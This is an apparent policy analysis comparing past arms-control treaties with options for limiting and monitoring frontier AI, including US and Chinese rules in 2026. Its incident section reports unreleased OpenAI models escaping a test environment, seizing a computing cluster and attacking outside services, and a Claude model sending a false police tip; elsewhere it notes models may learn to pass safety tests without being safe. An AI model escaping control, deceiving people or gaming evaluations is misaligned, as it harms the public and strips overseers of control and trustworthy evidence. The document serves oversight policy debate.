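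## How did limits work in earlier technology races?

Governments have often wanted to limit a weapon but not trusted a rival to do the same, and some have tried agreeing on limits they could check. Six attempts are relevant to AI: the Washington Naval Treaty (1922), the Baruch Plan for atomic energy (1946), the first agreements on strategic missiles (1972), the later missile treaties that ended with New START, the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the nuclear deal with Iran (2015). The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, and of the others, only the Biological Weapons Convention is still in force.

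### Why rivals rarely agree to limits

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would notice cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other. But an inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

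In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *k* what the effort costs, and τ the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be the gain from having the new weapon rather than getting caught, and *S* the most that keeping the deal can be worth to the state. Leaving out a discount for delay, the state has reason to comply if

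[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the value of the deal multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the deal ends if the other side detects the effort or if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious. If *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 10%, a 22% chance of detection in each period is enough to deter cheating. If the state could arm twice as fast, with λ at 20%, the chance of detection would have to be about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why imperfect monitoring can work and why a weapon that a state can build quickly needs closer monitoring.

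Inspection can also reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires that much inspection, no deal is possible.

The trade-off between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets depends on what is being limited and what other activities are nearby. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without searching the rest of the country. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller operation that could be done at many military bases, and the tests look much like ordinary explosives testing. To verify a ban on that step, inspectors would need broad access to secret military sites. Closed societies also have more to lose from inspections, because inspectors may discover things that an open society would already have published.

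### Limits that each side could check from outside

States avoid the trade-off if they can check a limit without entering each other's territory. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. In the Washington treaty of February 1922 they fixed the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3, with France and Italy at 1.67 each. They also stopped most new construction for ten years, and the United States gave up about a dozen unfinished ships. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for less. Japan accepted the lower ratio, and in return the Americans and British promised not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific.

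The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, without reaching agreement. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain did not want them to discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman think inspection would otherwise have worked, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919. But Germany evaded that supervision by secretly training airmen in the Soviet Union, so inspections confined to one country's territory could miss violations abroad.

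The treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the naval rivalry shifted to building many cruisers of that size, until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited their number too. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the cap. The British discovered that one Italian cruiser was too heavy in 1936, when it stopped at Gibraltar for repairs about five years after entering service. These breaches did little to change the balance. Japan's open withdrawal changed it much more. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

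Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles, as spies and newspapers had let rivals count battleships. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, but the two countries reached no agreement. In 1972 they signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count silos and submarines reliably. That is probably part of the explanation, but the balance of missiles had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up.

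SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles against 1,054 American ones. The United States accepted the smaller number because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, neither of which the agreement limited. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, much as navies had built more cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships.

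The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, let each country defend only two sites (later one) against incoming missiles, so each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses this treaty to explain how an agreement can win support from people who disagree about its purpose. The treaty offered something to those who wanted disarmament, those who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union.

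Under both agreements, each side monitored the other with its own tools, such as satellites and intercepted signals, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. These tools are called national technical means. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The radar never went into service. The treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew, after giving six months' notice, to build missile defences.

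### Limits that needed inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify compliance because the missiles were small and travelled on trucks, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

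In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for much less. Inspectors would continuously watch only one missile factory on each side. The United States developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Everybody knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

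This is Coe and Vaynman's strongest example, because the talks were stuck on inspection and moved forward once the inspectors needed to see less. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, also came to power in 1985, and a narrower inspection plan might have failed with his predecessors.

Iraq is an example of how arms limits can fail. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for him to open, because he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office in charge of concealing the programmes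 also ran his personal security. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing the risk that inspections posed to the regime. The United States took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. The claim about inspections is convincing, but it is doubtful that they would have prevented the war. Iraq let inspectors back in in November 2002, and they soon visited presidential sites. The inspectors had found no active programme and were asking for more time when the United States invaded. By then, American leaders may have wanted a new government in Baghdad whatever the inspectors reported.

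Long-range nuclear weapons were easier to inspect. The START treaty of 1991 and New START, which took effect in 2011, relied on satellites, data exchanges and visits to bases. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all. The total included launchers in storage because either side could otherwise return them to service and gain an advantage before the other could respond, a breach known as breakout. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data.

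Some monitoring continued through national technical means, which American analysts used to judge Russia's compliance. The State Department found no large-scale breach but thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not yet replied to a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The United States wants any successor treaty to include China. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there are no negotiations on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

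The deal that Iran signed with six major powers in 2015 was meant to slow any Iranian attempt to build a nuclear bomb. Before the deal, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. It agreed to run fewer centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and to keep a much smaller stock of enriched uranium, which lengthened that time to about a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closely watched its nuclear plants, but did not routinely visit the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman think there would probably have been no deal without it, because access to the bases would have given the United States a list of targets.

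The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from slightly exceeding the one on heavy water in 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018, and a year later Iran began openly exceeding the limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has not had access to those sites since, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) noted that Iran has also not let the agency into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year.

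In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provides for IAEA supervision. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* that the two governments contradicted each other about whether it covered the bombed sites. Iran said in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026). Coe and Vaynman would expect this from a state that fears showing its enemies what survived. A state moving uranium to a secret site would say the same, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

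### The Baruch Plan and the biological weapons ban

The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, would have required more access than any of these agreements. An international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The plan's designers thought inspection alone would fail if countries kept their own atomic plants, because inspectors would have to guess each plant's purpose. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding one run by a country would prove a violation.

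The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. The American order would have opened Stalin's closed country to foreigners and stopped his bomb project while the United States still had its monopoly. The Soviet order would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could see what Soviet scientists were doing. Even after scrapping its bombs, the United States would have kept the knowledge of how to build them. The Soviet Union abstained in the commission's vote in December 1946, and the plan had in practice failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

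The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already given up such weapons in 1969, so it lost nothing by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, but within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The West learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

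Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. Of all the cases, this is the most like AI. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, so inspectors would have had to look closely to learn anything, and drug companies had many secrets to keep from competitors.

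### How the agreements ended

The table sets out the results, with INF and New START in separate rows.

| Agreement | Limit | How the parties checked | Relative position | Cheating, and when others noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Capital ships, by tonnage | Spies, attachés, the press | Fixed at 5:5:3 | Oversized cruisers; one found about five years late | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed in 1936 |
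| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | Would have kept the American head start for a time | None, as it never took effect | Soviet Union refused it |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers; missile defences | Satellites and signals | Rough parity | Krasnoyarsk radar, found in 1983 before completion | SALT I's limits expired in 1977; US left ABM in 2002 |
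| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many | Russian cruise missile; US made the accusation in 2014, some six years after tests began | US left in 2019 |
| START to New START, 1991–2026 | Long-range warheads and launchers | Inspectors, data exchange, satellites | Equal ceilings | Perhaps a small excess of warheads in 2024, noticed within about a year | Russia suspended in 2023; expired in 2026 |
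| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Equal on paper; in fact a Soviet advantage | Huge Soviet programme; confirmed after about 15 years | Still in force |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Enrichment and uranium stocks | Inspectors, cameras, seals | Iran moved further from a bomb, in return for relief from sanctions | Minor excess in 2016, noticed at once; open breaches from 2019 | US left in 2018 |

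Nearly all of these agreements expired or ended when a country openly withdrew. Secret cheating played a large part only in the end of the INF Treaty. Japan, the United States and Russia each left or suspended a treaty because it no longer suited them, and better monitoring would not have prevented this. Perry World House's article *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about starting talks. Both sides have to be open to a deal before anybody can design a way to verify it.

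Treaties have also been vague about when they should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Washington, ABM and biological treaties, and found that none specified when its work would be done. They mostly dealt with parties that wanted to leave early, as the ABM Treaty did by allowing withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threatened a party's supreme interests. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests a notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Such a short period would protect the signatories from an outsider that was catching up, but it would also let either of them lawfully resume racing four months after giving notice.

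### Detection in time to respond

During the debates over the INF and START treaties, American opponents argued that the Soviet Union could always hide a few missiles. Supporters answered that verification did not have to be certain to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known version of this argument in 1988, saying that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it. Officials called this standard effective verification.

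The standard requires that detecting a violation and responding to it take less time in total than the violator needs to benefit from it. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing a violation in any month. They then have a 93% chance of noticing it within a year, but only a 49% chance within three months. These inspectors would be good enough for a weapon that takes two years to build, but not for one that takes three months.

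Arms controllers could therefore improve a deal by making cheating take longer, as well as by monitoring more closely. The deal with Iran did both. With a breakout time of two or three months, governments would have had little time to do anything except bomb, even if they found a violation promptly. Lengthening it to a year gave them time to try diplomacy and sanctions first. The United States found the radar at Krasnoyarsk late, perhaps four years after work began, but a single radar was of little use without a network of interceptors, which would have taken many more years to build.

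The size of the arsenals also helped. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, while adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. Russia has similar options. Either side could therefore have breached New START quickly, but doing so would not have been worthwhile, because each had enough warheads on submarines to retaliate whatever the other added. The biological convention fails the test however it is interpreted, because the Soviet Union could have produced weapons in quantity many years before outsiders could prove that it had a programme.

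It is very hard to estimate how long a violation of an AI agreement would take to give a country an advantage. If automation sped up research tenfold, three months of undetected work would equal two and a half years at the old pace. Inspectors who could have enforced the Washington treaty would then be far too slow. If AI keeps advancing at roughly its present speed and takes years to change armies, detecting a violation several months late might do little harm.

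### How far does the record apply to AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the present with the Cold War of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a rapid move to détente, based on AI arms control. The years after the Cuban missile crisis offer some support for this. But the main arms agreement that immediately followed, the 1963 test ban, covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and SALT I came only nine years later.

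These cases are also a selected sample, because governments rarely sign a treaty they expect to fail and most proposals that never got that far are forgotten. Failures such as the proposed 1964 freeze and the interwar talks on armies and air forces belong in the record as much as SALT I does. Several of the successes also fixed a balance that the parties already more or less accepted. The Washington ratios were close to what the navies had or could afford, and SALT I froze launchers near their existing numbers, so it is hard to say how much arming such treaties prevented. INF and the Iran deal are better evidence that an agreement can make states give up something they want, since each removed equipment already in use.

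It is unclear what balance the United States and China would accept. A freeze on models might suit both, since they are only months apart. But a treaty that froze compute would lock in a tenfold American lead, and those terms would be far worse for China than the ones Japan resented in 1922. China's position on nuclear weapons is a bad sign. On the day New START expired, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China would not join disarmament talks for the time being because its forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, so a dispute over chips could easily interrupt talks about AI.

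*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, and that no meaningful agreement is possible with states that don't share the American aim of stability. But the Soviet Union did not share that aim in 1972 either, when it agreed to arms limits with the United States. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, even a hostile state complies if monitoring is good enough that it would not gain from cheating. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger where monitoring is poor, as it was under the Biological Weapons Convention.

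Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about monitoring AI in their chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look the same and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but only in a small part of the economy, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector reading an AI model's code and training data might learn a great deal about both the country's army and its companies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent. The superpowers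 launched both from similar sites in the 1960s, but later put the missiles in hardened silos and left the rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

Other differences make AI even harder to limit. A president can order the navy to stop work on a ship but would probably need a new law to stop a private company's training run. A limit would also harm the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have made land forces easier to limit between the wars by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic harm would have been absurd. Destruction is also harder to verify for AI. Scrapping a battleship eliminates it, and inspectors can watch a missile being crushed, but a company that deletes a model's weights may still have another copy.

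Data centres are large and few, which answers much of this. The computers for a frontier training run fill buildings that are visible from space and can draw as much power as a city. In this respect they resemble the plants that make bomb material, the part of the nuclear problem that inspectors handle best. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre at 12 months. A cap on training compute would not require anyone to decide whether a model was military or civilian. It would also make stolen or hidden weights less useful, since they do little without chips. Inspectors would still need to learn how operators were using the chips without seeing their customers' data or the model itself, a problem similar to the one the INF sensor solved for missiles.

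Negotiators have tended to limit what they could count, and the rivals have then competed in something else. When treaties capped battleships, navies built more cruisers, and when they capped missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. Under a cap on compute, American and Chinese companies would probably compete in algorithms and data, which satellites can't see. Finke accepts that, for this reason, such a cap would not stop AI from improving. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved and agree each time on how much to lower it.

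## What could a government monitor on its own, without an agreement?

The United States can monitor the companies on its own territory and track the chips they sell abroad without limiting what anyone builds. It needs nobody's agreement to do either, whereas a cap on compute would need China's. China can do the same monitoring and tracking with its own companies.

A government monitoring on its own could have three aims, each requiring different information. To get warning of dangerous capabilities, it has to know what the best models can do, including unreleased ones. To protect models from theft, it has to know how well companies guard their weights and who can reach them. To prepare to verify a later agreement, it needs records of where the chips are and verification equipment that engineers have already tried to fool. American policy in 2026 concentrates on the first aim, mainly on warning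 of hacking.

### The law in December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), and to hand over the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The table shows the main rules and proposals since then, with China's for comparison.

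| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force since June 2026 | None; companies may offer early access to models |
| White House Accord (US) | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill in the House | Audits, incident reports, reports on risks from internal use |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
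| Interim Measures on generative AI (China) | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and filing for many public services |

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

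The White House completed the detailed framework for testing AI models in August but had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI were by then letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examine models before release. CAISI has more experience of this work than any other part of the civilian government, but it can't make a company submit a model.

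The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on the largest spenders. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to give a licensed outside assessor access to their unredacted records at any time. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

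So most of the binding rules are state laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's SB 53. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the California and New York laws require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but require nothing specific about AI that does AI research.

Chinese companies have more formal duties before they launch a product. A company offering a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. Much of the testing concerns political content. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and Beijing would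 learn little from them about a model's skill at hacking or research. It presumably has other ways of finding out, since Chinese companies can hardly refuse to answer its questions.

### Reports of training runs

A rule like Biden's is attractive mainly because it gives officials early notice. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 42 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would take a little over three months to finish the training. A company would only have to fill in a form at the start of the run to give officials that long to prepare.

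Such a report reveals the size of a model but not its abilities, and size is becoming a worse guide to ability. IFP estimates that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-operation model next year with 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count later training that substantially modifies a model, which would close one gap. But its summary says only that officials could raise the threshold, and they would have reason to lower it if a developer could reproduce a dangerous model's abilities with less computation.

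### Tests before release

Testing shows directly what a model can do, so it gives better warning than a report on compute. But it delays the developer somewhat, takes up staff time and risks a leak. Its most obvious limit is that a company can use a model internally for months before planning any release. Trump's order lets developers ask for an assessment while a model is still under development, but they are not required to.

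The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, which is one of the easier dangers to test because a break-in either works or fails. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the science can't yet support the talk of auditing and verifying. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. Even an honest, competent examiner might therefore approve a dangerous model.

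The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models found some of the widest gaps between them on tests that developers had not seen. The case is weaker for keeping the whole procedure secret, including how the government chooses the trusted partners who get early access.

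### Examiners inside the companies

An examiner stationed at an AI company can see models before the company decides to release them, and can notice when staff don't follow written policies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s for similar reasons. No American law provides for resident examiners at AI companies, but the evaluation group METR has tried a similar arrangement at Anthropic.

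METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July, including one for internal use only. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than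 it looked from outside.

For the second review, on AI that speeds up AI research, METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different dangers, comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the extra access helped. But both used evidence that the public could not see, and both reached less reassuring conclusions than Anthropic had.

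They were also slow. The second came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it described, and by then Anthropic had newer models. Resident examiners might shorten that delay. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a workspace (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto the analysis of its risks that they publish. This is probably the deepest access any outside group has had to a frontier developer. But Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could presumably end it, so a government that relied on such arrangements would learn less about companies with more to hide.

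### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports show how models behave in real use, which tests can only imitate. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, including those involving internal use. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research.

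Reporting deadlines help only after someone has noticed the incident. Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident starts when the company discovers it, so the deadline would not have made Anthropic discover this one sooner.

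A spam tip would probably not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical incident, which covers the theft of weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception by a model. The narrow definition limits paperwork, but it may leave out the small failures that best predict large ones. American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976 through a confidential system that gives pilots who report them some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI would put little burden on companies beyond embarrassment.

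Whistleblowers matter most when a company deliberately hides something. It took a defector to reveal the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes whistleblower protections in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, but the official summary of their July bill lists none.

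Whistleblower protections place almost no burden on an honest company, apart from a small risk that someone exposes a trade secret. But employees can report only the dangers they recognise, and if AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will be able to see what is going on.

### Checks on where exported chips are

Governments can also monitor the hardware after it leaves the country. In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means that the chip is within about 500 kilometres. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip had not gone to Shenzhen, without learning anything about what the chip was computing.

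A late reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler could disconnect the chip so that it never answered. Investigators would at least know which buyers to visit, and the lack of an answer could be enough evidence if export licences required regular answers. The check would not find chips made by Huawei, older Nvidia chips that nobody had set up for it, or chips that Chinese companies rent. According to IFP, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand. Those chips would have passed a location check, because they were where they were supposed to be. To catch such cases, officials have to know who is using a data centre, which is the purpose of the November rule on remote access.

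IFP wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory, and wants BIS, the export control agency, to keep a registry of chips and their buyers. It argues that reliable checks would also let the United States export more freely to friendly countries. For Nvidia, losing customers' trust would probably be a bigger problem than the engineering. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer for alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Customers in other countries may also worry about backdoors.

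### What Amodei and IFP propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airliners. Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only transparency, because nobody knew which tests would be useful. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to require tests by a qualified third party for all models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run them. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

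Amodei would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. This goes beyond monitoring, although the power would depend on test results. The comparison with airliners overstates how well AI can be tested today. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing breaks, but Cotra argues that nobody can yet do the equivalent for loss of control. Tests for hacking are much closer to that standard, so compulsory testing could sensibly begin with them.

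Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the rules turn out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill from October as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that the draft was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

IFP puts more emphasis on informing officials than on letting them forbid things. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of them working inside the AI companies. IFP says a rack-sized AI system can cost $3 million or more, so the annual budget is about the price of 28 of them. IFP also asks companies to publish how they divide their compute, how often people review work done by AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It would require companies to disclose only information about risk management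 and leave the rest voluntary.

IFP's other proposals prepare for an agreement that may never come. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for verifying how a data centre uses its chips. IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, that would give researchers hardware to practise on and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also suggests a contest in which each team runs a small cluster under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The United States could do all of this alone, and would learn which methods fail before relying on them.

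### Does monitoring cost the country ground?

American companies told the White House that compulsory testing would slow them down while their Chinese rivals faced no equivalent duty, according to The Next Web. Chinese companies do face compulsory testing, but it mostly covers content and doesn't extend to internal models. No known Chinese rule matches what Amodei proposes.

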